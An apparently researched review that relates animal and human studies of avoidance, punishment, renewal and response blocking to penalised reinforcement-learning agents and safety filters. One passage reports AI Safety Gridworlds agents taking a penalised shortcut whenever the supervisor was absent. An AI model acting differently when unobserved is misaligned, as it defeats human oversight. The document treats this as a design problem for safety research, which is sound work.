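As long as this animal jumps, its outcome is the same whether the shocks are on or off. If it happens to stay after the shocks have ended, it saves the effort of a jump, and δ is +1. That raises its preference for staying by 0.1, but the gap between its preferences for jumping and staying is 9.

Moutoussis and colleagues describe a more detailed model, first published in 2008, that divides the time between signal and shock into steps. The animal moves through states 1 to 5 and receives the shock in state 6. It can jump to safety from any state along the way. The shock first lowers the value of state 5, then state 4, and so on back to the signal. Once the animal learns to jump from state 1, it rarely reaches the later states again, so they keep their low values after the shocks have stopped.

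This model also reproduces the slow decline in the rodents' jumping. An animal sometimes jumps late, from state 3 for example. No harm follows, so state 3 looks slightly less bad and the animal lingers there a little more often. Its jumps come later and later, and eventually it stops jumping. How long this takes depends on how often the simulated animal makes such mistakes, and a modeller can set that rate to fit either a dog that keeps jumping for a long time or a rat that stops sooner. The models are therefore better at explaining why avoidance persists than at predicting how long it will last.

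### No news about an untried action

All of these models share one feature with artificial agents: whoever stops trying an action gets no news about it. If a policy gives an action a probability of 0.0001 at each opportunity, the expected wait for the first retry is

1/0.0001 = 10,000 opportunities.

If agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an avoided action at each opportunity, half of them will try it again within about 6,900 opportunities. A dog with the same chance of staying put on each trial would take more than 27 years on average to do so if it had one trial a day. A simulated agent can get through 10,000 opportunities in minutes, but only if its route still brings it to where it could take the action.

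Random exploration ends this isolation. Suppose the value learner in the three-action task has an estimate of −98 for the disastrous action when the penalty ends. Without exploration, the estimate would stay at −98 for ever. If the learner still explores in 10 per cent of its choices, it needs to try that action 44 times to lift the estimate above the safe action's 1, which takes about 1,300 choices.

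Jerker Denrell and James March called the resulting bias the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 1.5. Learners try the risky option once and return to it only if it looks better than the safe one. Half of them get 0 and never go back, so nothing corrects their mistake. The other half get 3 and at first expect 3 every time, but they keep trying the option and their estimates fall towards 1.5. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, even if the learner gives good and bad results equal weight.

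This bias is useful to a designer who wants an agent to avoid a catastrophe. It does harm when the action turned out badly only by chance, or when it has since become safe and the agent needs it.

A retry doesn't always bring much news either. Moutoussis and colleagues show with Bayes' rule that a harmless try must make a situation look safer, provided the learner gives some weight to the possibility that it is safe. If p is the prior probability that it is safe and h the chance that a dangerous situation does no harm on one try, the probability after a harmless try is

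p / (p + h(1 − p)).

If p, the probability that the action is safe, starts at 0.1 and the danger strikes nine times in ten, one harmless try raises p to 0.53. If the danger strikes once in 10,000 tries, one harmless try raises p only to 0.10001. Avoidance of a frequent harm can therefore end soon after the first retry, while justified caution about a rare one should last through thousands of harmless tries. A learner that only averages its rewards does not stay cautious about rare harms in this way.

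Moutoussis and colleagues also conclude from the same proof that avoidance can slow the loss of a mistaken belief but can't strengthen it, because a successful escape is at worst no evidence either way. To explain why anxiety disorders nevertheless grow, they suggest that some anxious people count a harmless outcome as a narrow escape, so that an uneventful visit to a café becomes evidence that something terrible nearly happened. Labrenz and colleagues describe a related inference, in which people take the relief that follows avoidance as proof that there was danger. An RL agent doesn't treat safe outcomes as evidence of danger unless a designer builds that in, for instance by penalising near misses.

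A lack of information only partly explains why animals keep avoiding a danger that has passed. Wistar-Kyoto rats had slowed down by the end of a session without shocks and had stayed put without harm, yet they jumped again on the first trial of the next session. Long training itself also seems to prolong avoidance. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats learned over 8 or 20 days to reach a safe platform when a tone sounded. The experimenters then blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days, so both groups had the same chance to learn that the tone was harmless. At the end, the rats trained for 20 days still froze more than those trained for 8, and they kept avoiding.

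A history of avoidance doesn't by itself prevent an animal from learning that the danger has passed. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) compared rats that had learned to avoid shocks with a control group across three experiments. Both groups lost their fear of the warning signal to a similar extent once the shocks stopped.

### Agents that kept away after the penalty ended

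In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) tested whether artificial agents show the same persistence. The agents were actor-critic networks trained with PPO in small grid worlds. In one world, a valuable goal lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15 per cent as much lay at the same distance in the open. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73 per cent of the time. Agents that lost reward whenever lava was in view chose the valuable goal less often as the penalty rose, and never at the highest penalty. In a second world, a penalty on one square of the short route led agents to take a long detour.

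Prasad then continued training the most avoidant agents in three groups. One group kept the original penalty, and the other two trained without it. One of those two also received a new penalty for taking the *safe* route, and this penalty shrank to zero during training. The new penalty forced the agents to face the route they had been avoiding, much as therapists and experimenters do by preventing an avoidance response. The table shows how often the agents took the avoided route afterwards.

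| Original penalty | Penalty kept | Penalty removed | Forced exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava in view | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| One square on the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The figures after removal each come from five training runs, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.39. One run returning completely to the feared route and the other four not at all would give that margin. The exposure results are consistent with complete returns in 14 of 15 runs and 9 of 10. If the runs did divide this way, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the lava world about once in 200 experiments. The difference is therefore probably real, but 0.20 is a very rough estimate of the share of agents that return unaided.

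Prasad's agents dropped some other habits as soon as the cause was gone. Agents that had learned to sit on a square that paid a repeated bonus spent 68 per cent of their time there while the bonus lasted, and none once it had ended. An agent that keeps collecting a bonus can detect at once when it stops. The contrast is therefore good evidence that avoidance lasts because agents that stay away from a penalty don't find out when it has been removed. Rewarding agents for reaching the route they avoided failed for the same reason, since they never went there to collect the reward.

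Prasad calls the result of forced exposure genuine relearning, since the agents kept taking the feared route after the new penalty on the safe route had faded. But the agents may have learned to avoid the safe route, and that avoidance could also have outlasted its penalty. In the lava world, exposed agents chose the risky goal 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for ordinary agents. The risky goal was worth more, which gave them good reason to prefer it, so both kinds of learning may have contributed.

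The evidence for persistence comes only from grid worlds. Prasad also trained agents in a three-dimensional setting with camera-like images, but even unpenalised agents always went round the threat there, so the penalty could add no avoidance that might persist or fade after its removal.

Prasad's agents also had another route to reward. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) describes a 1943 experiment by John Whiting and Mowrer with a similar layout. Animals learned one route to food, received punishment on it until they gave it up, and then found a new route open. They never used the old one again. Solomon observes that most experiments in which punishment worked only for a time had offered no other way to the reward, so the subject had to risk punishment or go hungry. An agent whose only route to reward runs past the catastrophic action may try that action again much sooner than Prasad's agents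 did.

The shuttle box differs from a forbidden action in a similar way. A dog that stops jumping saves a little effort, whereas a rat that returns to a punished lever gets food. The disastrous action in the three-action task also gives a larger reward than the safe one. Mistakes are equally rare in both cases, but the animal or agent learns more from each one when the avoided action has its own reward.

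### Persistence and forgetting

A lack of new evidence can preserve avoidance for thousands of trials, but only while the learner's memory doesn't change. A neural network's memory changes as it trains on other states, so without new examples of catastrophes, it forgets to avoid them.

Even a modest drift in the probability of retrying an action can change how long avoidance lasts. Suppose the probability starts at 0.0001 and doubles every 1,000 opportunities. Half of the agents will retry the action within about 2,500 opportunities, compared with 6,900 if there is no drift. If the probability instead halves every 1,000 opportunities, only about 13 per cent will ever retry it. The Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues studied drifted much further than this, in both directions.

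Where the agent makes its choice probably also affects whether avoidance lasts. Prasad's agents still had to choose between a safe goal and a feared one in every run, and they received a reward each time they chose the safe one, so continued training could keep strengthening that choice. An agent that has learned to stay far from a cliff gets no such practice at the edge. It may keep turning away early while its reluctance to step off weakens, and nobody will notice the change until something brings it to the edge again.

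## How punished behaviour comes back

The dogs in the shuttle box jumped to avoid shocks, and jumping earned them nothing else. A penalised agent is more like a hungry rat that gets shocks for pressing a lever that still delivers food. Both are rewarded and penalised for the same action, and when the penalty ends, the reward is still a reason to act.

### A slap on the paw

In 1938 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner published an experiment in which a lever stopped delivering food and then slapped the paws of rats that pressed it. According to Solomon, the rats pressed less for a while, then more than rats normally do once food has stopped. In total, they pressed as many times before giving up as they would have without the slaps. Skinner concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily, and he left it out of the ideal community in his novel *Walden Two*.

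William Estes used electric shocks instead, in experiments he published in 1944 and reviewed in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967). In one, rats pressed for food during one or five hours of training. Then the food stopped, and for 40 minutes every press brought a shock. Over the next four days, with neither food nor shocks, the rats began to press again. Those with one hour of training caught up with a group that had never had shocks, and those with five hours overtook it. But the unpunished group had trained for only one hour, so the longer training may explain why the five-hour rats overtook it.

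In another experiment the punishment lasted ten minutes. Half the rats then spent two hours in the box with the lever removed, while the others stayed out of the box. Once the lever was back, the first group's pressing recovered much faster. Estes inferred that punishment works largely by making the animal afraid of the lever's surroundings, and that this fear had faded during the two uneventful hours. Making the action impossible had therefore undone part of the punishment's effect. An action mask might have a similar but weaker effect on an actor-critic agent. The critic's low value estimate for the surroundings could recover, but the masked action's logit would get no update.

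Shocks unrelated to pressing also suppressed pressing, which gave Estes some support for the fear explanation. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews later evidence that fear matters mainly at the start. In one experiment, rats began to connect the shock with the particular response only towards the end of the first session, and did so fully in the next. Estes's short punishments may have ended before his rats had learned much beyond fear, which would help explain why their pressing recovered so soon.

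In 1966 Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested another explanation. The shocks had begun just as the food stopped, so the rats could have learned that a shock meant no food was coming, and they would have had reason to try again once the shocks ended. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* by switching shocks on and off for three groups of rats after their food had ended. They found some evidence that the shocks acted as a signal in the group whose shocks had begun when the food stopped. All the other changes in behaviour seemed to come from the unpleasantness of the shock. An RL agent can't use a penalty as a signal in this way unless its policy receives past rewards as an input.

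### What makes suppression last

Solomon called the claim that punishment is weak a legend. He noted that shocks between about 0.1 and 4 milliamperes can produce almost any result, depending on their strength. Animals notice the weakest shocks but don't stop responding, and may treat them as a sign that food is coming. Stronger shocks suppress the response temporarily, and it later recovers completely. With even stronger shocks, some suppression lasts, and after the strongest, experimenters see no recovery.

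In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), punished rats stopped pressing a bar for food and still held back two weeks later. When the experimenters raised the time without food from 23 hours to 47 and then 71, only one of four rats started again. Estes also accepted that a long period of severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely. Skinner's conclusion therefore fits mild, brief punishment but not punishment in general.

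At a given intensity, punishment suppresses a response more when it follows sooner, and less when the experimenter has raised its strength slowly, because the animal gets used to it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues add that a dependable link between response and shock strengthens learning. In RL, delay weakens a penalty through discounting, and inconsistency weakens it by lowering its average size. Basic RL algorithms have no counterpart to habituation, although software that rescales rewards by their recent spread can shrink a penalty in a similar way.

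The order of reward and punishment affects animals far more than agents. Solomon describes cats that received shocks while eating and became so reluctant to eat there that some might have starved. When a shock came before food and signalled it, cats began eating within five seconds. A standard RL agent adds the reward and penalty together, so their order within a single step has no effect.

Even weak punishment can have a lasting effect when there is another way to get the reward, as it did for the animals that found a new route to food in Whiting and Mowrer's experiment. Solomon also reports preliminary observations of puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. Later, when they had only horsemeat, they would starve rather than eat it. A designer should therefore pair a penalty with a good safe route to the same goal, though avoidance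 this strong can be harmful if the safe option disappears, as it did for the puppies.

### Four ways back

A response that has disappeared can return, and experimenters have isolated several causes. The passage of time alone can bring it back, an effect called *spontaneous recovery*. *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* (Goode and Maren, 2018) traces the first report of this effect to Ivan Pavlov. One of his dogs had stopped salivating at a signal that no longer brought food, but salivated again when he repeated the signal after a delay.

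In *reinstatement*, a free sample of the reward or another trigger brings the response back. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues cite experiments in which punishment had stopped animals from taking an opioid. An injection of an opioid or a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, made them start again.

*Reacquisition* happens when the response starts to earn its reward again. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe an experiment in which some rats had extinction training, where a response no longer brought alcohol, and others did not. When alcohol was available again, the rats with this training responded less at the start of the session, but both groups made about the same number of responses overall. In a later experiment, a cue that reminded rats of extinction reduced renewal but didn't stop them returning to alcohol when it was available again.

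*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of *renewal*, the return of a response after a change of surroundings. Six rats learned to press the middle one of five levers for condensed milk. The researchers then moved them to a box that looked and smelled different, where pressing earned nothing, and the rats nearly stopped. When they returned to the first box, still without milk, five of the six pressed more in the first session. They pressed at no more than a quarter of their original rates, and the effect faded after two sessions.

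Renewal and reacquisition have the clearest counterparts in RL. An agent's policy depends on what it observes, so new surroundings can bring back a punished action immediately, even if the agent's weights are fixed. If the agent is still learning, restoring the reward can retrain it to take the action. The two effects can also combine, because an agent that returns to the action in new surroundings would often still be rewarded, which would strengthen the action. By contrast, experimenters usually withhold the reward during a renewal test, so the renewed response dies away.

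### Punished in one box, tested in another

Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers showed in 2015 that renewal also follows punishment. Their rats learned to press a lever for food in one box, A. In a different box, B, presses still earned food but sometimes also brought a brief shock, and the rats soon pressed much less. In later tests without food or shocks, the rats pressed more in A than in B. In a further experiment, pressing also returned in a third box, C, where the rats had neither learned to press nor been punished.

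A general fear of box B doesn't explain this. Marchant and colleagues report that shocks had no effect on pressing for food in other rats, which received them at the same moments as the punished rats regardless of what they were doing. Bouton and Schepers also trained rats to make one response in A and punished it in B, and did the reverse with a second response. Each response returned only in the box where the rats had learned it. Fear of a whole box would have suppressed both responses there.

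Marchant and colleagues had found the same effect with alcohol in 2013. They regard punishment as a better model of human abstinence than extinction, because people usually give up a drug to avoid its harms, while they can still get it. A punished animal learns that its response brings a shock as well as a reward, whereas in extinction it learns that the response brings nothing.

Relapse after punishment and relapse after extinction also differ in the brain, so similar relapse behaviour can have different causes. Temporarily silencing the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in motivation, reduced rats' relapse to alcohol after either punishment or extinction. But silencing the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in fear and reward, reduced the return to cocaine-seeking after extinction and increased it after punishment.

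With matched training, rats show about as much renewal after punishment as after extinction, and about as much recovery after a week's rest. The two groups differ when pressing earns food again without shocks, the situation an agent faces once its penalty ends. Extinguished rats then take up pressing faster than they first learned it, while punished rats take about as long as they did the first time. The punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available, so the return to ordinary feeding changes less for them. Punished behaviour therefore does come back, but not always as rapidly as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues' general description suggests.

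### A new lesson on top of the old one

The usual explanation of renewal is that punishment leaves the original learning in place. The animal still knows that pressing brings food, but it also learns that pressing *here* brings a shock. Its surroundings determine which lesson controls its behaviour. Psychologists call this retroactive interference because the later lesson interferes with the earlier one.

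Two findings about extinction, which seems to work like punishment, support this explanation. When Benavides and colleagues returned rats to their first box, most spread their presses across the five levers much as they had during training, rather than as they had at the end of extinction, so some of the original pattern had evidently survived. *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal* (2011) found that renewal was stronger when rats had trained for longer with the reward, which shouldn't have happened if extinction had erased that training.

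The surroundings may signal to the animal which consequence to expect, or they may inhibit the response directly. Marchant and colleagues report that experiments on extinguished responses support direct inhibition, but nobody had done comparable experiments with drug rewards. Bouton and Schepers's two-response experiment fits direct inhibition well, since each box suppressed only the response that had been punished there.

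Renewal may also reflect a reasonable inference. The rats had never received a shock for pressing in box A, so they had no direct evidence that pressing was dangerous there. Their pressing, which the experimenter counts as relapse, may show that they had learned accurately where the punishment applied. This is a problem for a designer who wants an agent to avoid an action everywhere but can penalise it in only a few places.

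### People who don't learn what they are punished for

Some punished behaviour continues because the learner never connected it with the punishment. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues had 135 people play a computer game in which each click on either of two planets had a 50 per cent chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicks on one planet also had a 20 per cent chance of summoning a pirate ship that took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet summoned a harmless ship just as often. In half of these encounters, the player could buy a shield for 50 points.

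A click earned 50 points on average, but on the dangerous planet it also took away about 4 per cent of the player's total. Without a shield, anyone with more than about 1,250 points would therefore lose more than they earned by clicking there. Yet even after three rounds, 92 of the 135 players showed no preference for the safe planet, and as a group these 92 made no significant gain in points. The other 43 switched to the safe planet.

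The two groups disliked the losses equally, and both knew which ship attacked. The players who didn't switch had not learned that their own clicks on one planet summoned the attacking ship. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) had earlier given the same explanation for rats.

*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* describes three experiments in which researchers told people which action led to punishment. Of the 404 participants, 104 had already learned from experience to avoid that action, 191 avoided it only after being told, and 109 continued even then. The largest group needed to know what caused the punishment rather than to be punished more severely.

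Credit assignment is the RL term for working out which action caused an outcome. In the planets game, the ship appeared 1.5 seconds after the click that summoned it, long enough for a player to click on something else. Similarly, an agent penalised several actions late can lower its preference for an action that didn't cause the penalty. If it then keeps taking the action that did, a larger penalty may only suppress more of its harmless behaviour. Penalising a blocked attempt as soon as it occurs avoids the delay. Before treating repeated disasters as relapse, a designer should check whether the agent had ever learned to avoid the action.

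### When caution is what returns

Renewal can bring back avoidance as well as punished behaviour. Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021), in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, trained 48 rats to prevent a shock by crossing a shuttle box when they heard a tone or a noise. For the next five days the sounds came without shocks (extinction), and the rats crossed less and less. When the researchers then tested each sound, the rats crossed 3.2 times on average in the surroundings where extinction of that sound had taken place and 4.3 times in other surroundings. They also crossed more in a test after a week than in one after a day.

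*Renewal of instrumental avoidance in humans* found the same effect in people. They first learned to avoid in one setting, then learned in another that avoidance was unnecessary. They avoided more when a warning signal appeared in the first setting than in the second.

In all these experiments, a change of surroundings brought back the behaviour learned first, whether that was pressing or avoiding. A penalty given from the start of training might therefore have a more lasting effect than one added after the action has been rewarded for a long time. Estes's finding that rats with more food training resisted punishment more also suggests this. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared early and late penalties for the same response.

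### Renewal in a simple learning agent

A very simple policy can reproduce renewal without a separate memory for each lesson. Suppose an agent chooses between a disastrous action and a safe one, and its preference for the disastrous action is

z = s + c,

where s is a weight that applies everywhere and c is a weight for the current place. The probability of the disastrous action is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). All weights start at 0, and each update changes s and the current c by the same amount. The agent first earns rewards for the action in place A until z reaches 6. It then receives penalties in place B until z falls to −3 there.

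| Stage | s | c in A | c in B | Probability in A | Probability in B | Probability in a new place, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After rewards in A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| After penalties in B | 0 | 3 | −3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The penalties have almost eliminated the action in B, but the agent still takes it 95 per cent of the time in A and half the time in C. If the penalties had come in A instead, the agent would take the action 5 per cent of the time there and 18 per cent of the time in a new place. The action therefore returns most in the place where the agent earned the rewards, less in a new place, and least when rewards and penalties came in the same place and only the test is elsewhere. Campese and colleagues note that experiments on conditioned fear usually show this order too, although they found no difference between the three arrangements in their own avoidance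 experiment.

The match between rats and RL agents shows that an agent's avoidance can fail in a new place even if the agent has forgotten nothing. Rats and RL agents could still have different mechanisms, since any learner that divides credit between an action and its surroundings could produce the same order.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task that resembles a renewal experiment. The shortest route to a goal crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see whether it is there. The designers wanted the agent to take the longer route every time. Both deep RL algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

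The agents acted consistently with the reward they had received, because nobody had penalised the shortcut in unsupervised runs. The same was true of the rats in box A. More training wouldn't have helped, since the reward favoured the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise the shortcut in some apparently unsupervised runs, or hide the supervisor's presence from the agent.

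### Avoidance on an unfamiliar map

An agent can also fail when the penalty would apply everywhere but the danger has moved. Another task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* trains an agent to cross a grid beside lava, then shifts the edge of the lava slightly for the test. The same two algorithms did well on the training map and failed on the new ones, because they had learned a route that was safe on the training map rather than learning to avoid lava.

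Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, found that agents trained on a limited number of maps could behave perfectly on those maps and still cause catastrophes on new ones. In a grid world, averaging the estimates of several separately trained networks significantly reduced these catastrophes, as did adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions.

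Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a more complex video game. But disagreement between the networks helped predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps. An agent could use this disagreement as a cue to ask a human for help, even where it hadn't learned which action to avoid.

The two-weight policy shows why more varied training should help. Suppose the agent again earns rewards in A, but then receives penalties in equal amounts in n different places until z is −3 in each. The shared weight s ends at 3 − 6n/(n + 1).

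| Places with penalties | Probability in a new place | Probability in A, where only rewards came |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 12% | 73% |
| 10 | 8% | 63% |
| 100 | 5% | 51% |

When training includes more places, the agent has to put more of its avoidance into the weight that applies everywhere, so the avoidance carries over almost fully to new places. But it never carries over fully to A, however many other places the training includes. A designer who varies the training maps also needs to penalise the action in the settings where it used to earn rewards. In a real network, the spread depends on how similar the network's internal features are across places, as it did when suppression reached unvisited states in Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments.

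It also helps if the penalty depends on something that signals danger on any map, such as how fast the robot approaches an obstacle, which *CBF-RL* penalised. The robot trained that way still reached its goal in most random environments without the filter. But those environments were new arrangements of familiar obstacles, so success there doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid a different kind of danger.

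## What blocking teaches animals and people

Experimenters and therapists have blocked behaviour in animals and people for more than half a century, but most of their results concern response prevention, which stops a protective action rather than a dangerous one. When rats in these studies avoided less after blocking, they were fleeing less from a signal that had become harmless, so the finding doesn't show that filters make agents reckless.

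| Arrangement | Action the learner can't take | What the learner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Response prevention | The protective one | That the harm no longer comes |
| Protective action left available | None | Nothing about the harm while it protects itself |
| Safety filter | The dangerous one | Nothing about the harm while the filter works |

A filter is more like a protective action that a person is free to use than like response prevention, because the filter and the protective action both keep the learner from seeing what would have happened without them. The closest match to a filter is a therapist physically blocking self-injury.

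### Shutting the way out

Response prevention forces an animal that always jumps to find out that the shocks have ended. Morrie Baum, who reviewed this research in 1970, had found in his own experiments that rats gave up the avoidance response sooner after a longer block, and that rats trained with more traumatic shocks needed a longer block. Therapists use the same principle when they ask patients to face what they fear without their usual precautions. Dymond (2019), in *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders*, calls this the most effective treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

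Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, point out that the older animal studies counted how many trials an animal took to stop responding once the block was gone, but not how often it responded at the start. No group stopped immediately, so the response had probably returned before it faded.

Vervliet and Indekeu looked for this return in 20 young adults, mostly psychology students, who watched pictures of an office with a desk lamp. When the lamp turned blue, an uncomfortable electric shock followed. When it turned yellow, nothing did. The experiment then went through four stages:

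- For eight presentations of each colour, a red button appeared on the screen, and clicking it cancelled the shock.
- The button disappeared and the shocks stopped, for eight presentations of each colour in one group and twelve in the other.
- The button came back for four presentations of each colour, still without shocks.
- The button disappeared again for the last four.

While people could click the button, they rated the blue lamp as less and less dangerous. When the button disappeared, their ratings jumped back to about where they had been before they had it. The lower ratings had depended on the button, and people had learned little about the lamp itself from the trials on which they clicked. With no button and no shocks, their ratings and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, gradually fell.

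Then the button returned, and people clicked it again, mostly at the blue lamp. They clicked less than in the first stage, but response prevention had not ended the avoidance. When the button disappeared again, the danger ratings rose above their level at the end of the shock-free stage.

One explanation is that some fear remained. Even after twelve presentations without a shock, people rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one. They also lost nothing by clicking. Even if each click lost them a tenth of a point, and a shock were as bad as losing 100 points, clicking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a shock was above one in a thousand, so very little doubt is enough to keep people clicking.

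Rats go back to avoiding shocks even when doing so keeps them from food. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* (Bravo-Rivera, Roman-Ortiz and colleagues, 2015), a platform protected rats from shocks but kept them from a lever that delivered food. The researchers removed the platform and played the warning tone without shocks until the tone reduced each rat's lever-pressing by no more than a quarter, which took three to five daily sessions. Vervliet and Indekeu report that the rats' avoidance returned significantly when the researchers put the platform back the next day. Vervliet and Indekeu describe the rats' fear as completely extinguished, but some may have remained here too, since a rat could still press less during the tone and meet the criterion.

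Fear can also remain after avoidance stops. This happens in procedures Dymond describes, where the shocks keep coming whatever the subject does, until it stops trying to prevent them. A therapist or experimenter who measures only fear or only avoidance can therefore easily misjudge the other.

### When the option stays in view

The button's return was a noticeable change on the screen, and a change of surroundings can by itself bring back an extinguished response. Vervliet and Indekeu therefore ran a second experiment, with 20 new participants, in which they kept the button on the screen and gave people written instructions about when not to click it. Nobody clicked when it was forbidden. People resumed when clicking was allowed again, but the drop from their original rate was larger than in the first experiment.

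Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that people learn not to avoid more effectively when the means of avoidance is in front of them. The evidence is modest because it compares two separate experiments, each with 20 people, without random assignment between them. It raises the question of whether an artificial agent learns more restraint when the forbidden action remains among its options. An action mask removes the option, so the action's logit gets no gradient. A filter that penalises attempts leaves the option in place and gives the agent practice at not choosing it. But the participants were following an instruction, whereas the agent follows a reward, so the human result is only a reason to test the idea in agents.

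Response prevention did seem to reduce unnecessary avoidance in anxious people, although much of everyone's avoidance of the former danger remained. In the two experiments combined, people with higher scores on an anxiety questionnaire clicked more often at the *yellow* lamp, which had never preceded a shock (a correlation of 0.35). This correlation disappeared after the shock-free stage.

### Protection that hides the evidence

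In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) tested whether a protective response stops people from learning that a danger has passed. Participants first learned that a signal came before a shock and that pressing a button would prevent the shock. The researchers then presented the signal repeatedly without shocks. Only one of the two groups could press the button during this stage.

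In a final test, neither group had the button. The people who had gone without it earlier no longer expected a shock, and their skin conductance showed little reaction to the signal. Those who had been able to press it still expected shocks and still reacted strongly. Lovibond and colleagues call this *protection from extinction*. Both groups had earlier seen the signal without a shock, but those with the button could attribute the absence of a shock to pressing it.

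A filter also hides evidence, in this case evidence that an action is harmful. If the software credits each outcome to the replacement action, a Q-learner with a lookup table keeps the estimate it had for the blocked action when the filter came on. A block that starts after the agent has learned to avoid the action can therefore preserve that avoidance indefinitely, whereas a block that is there from the beginning keeps the agent from learning that the action is harmful. A neural network's estimate could still drift in either case.

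The comparison fails in one respect, because Lovibond and colleagues' participants knew what the button did and could reason that a shock would have come without it. People with a button continue to overestimate a danger, while an agent behind a silent filter can learn to underestimate one if the software records the safe result as the outcome of the action the agent *proposed*.

The more reliably a protective response works, the less it seems to let a learner find out that the danger has gone. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (van Uijen and colleagues, 2018) compared a behaviour that ruled out the threat with one that only reduced it, in two experiments. In both, the behaviour that ruled it out prevented people from learning that the danger had gone. Dymond mentions a related result from 2017, in which people whose response had cancelled only some of the shocks gave it up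 sooner, once the shocks stopped, than people whose response had always worked. In *Escape the bear and fall to the lion*, people who avoided more while they could showed a larger difference between their reactions to threat and safety signals once avoidance was impossible.

### Rats that lost their fear anyway

*Protection from extinction* isn't universal. The 2024 study *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* used the platform task again and paired each rat that could step onto a platform with a partner that had no platform. The partner received a shock whenever the first rat did, so both heard the same tones and got the same shocks, but only the first rat had any control over the shocks.

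Rats with and without a history of avoidance lost their fear at similar rates, both in the first experiment, which removed the platform, and in the second, which left it in place. The researchers had expected access to the platform to slow the learning, as the button did in people, but the rats used it significantly less after a single session without shocks. In a third experiment, the rats with a history of avoidance stopped freezing somewhat faster than their partners.

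The most likely reason these results differ from the human ones is that avoidance meant giving up food. A rat on the platform can't press the lever for food, so it has a reason to step off, and when it does, it learns that the tone is harmless. In the study's interpretation, avoidance would impair extinction if it had no realistic drawback. With only about a dozen rats in each group, though, these experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

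A designer can't rely on lost reward to correct a filtered agent in this way. The agent loses reward when a blocked attempt leaves it idle, much as the rat loses reward by staying on the platform. But stepping off the platform lets the rat learn whether a shock still follows the tone, while an agent that stops attempting the blocked action learns nothing about the disaster.

### Blocking self-injury

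Some people with severe developmental disabilities repeatedly hurt themselves, for instance by poking their eyes or chewing their hands until the skin breaks. When the behaviour continues whether or not anyone reacts to it, therapists suspect the sensation itself is the reward. One treatment is *response blocking*, in which a therapist puts a hand in the way each time the person attempts the harmful act, stopping it as a filter does.

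Blocking often reduces the behaviour. It may work as extinction, because the act no longer produces its sensation, or as punishment, because being stopped is unpleasant. Dorothea Lerman and Brian Iwata devised a way to tell these apart in 1996, while treating a man who mouthed his hands. They varied the proportion of attempts that the therapist blocked. If blocking is extinction, the behaviour should persist when the therapist blocks only some attempts, because the others still produce the sensation. If blocking is punishment, occasional blocks can be enough to suppress the behaviour, just as occasional shocks can.

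The three-action task shows why the test works. The safe action always earns 1. The disastrous action earns 2 whenever it gets past the filter, and a blocked attempt either earns 0 or incurs a penalty of 3.

| Attempts blocked | Average reward if a block earns 0 | Average reward if a block costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −3 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Under a complete block, both agents prefer the safe action and look alike. When the filter stops only a quarter of attempts, the agent that just loses its turn does better by choosing the disastrous action, while the penalised agent still does better by avoiding it. A designer could run the same test in a simulator, weakening the filter in steps while training continues, to find out whether the agent avoids the action only when it is reliably blocked.

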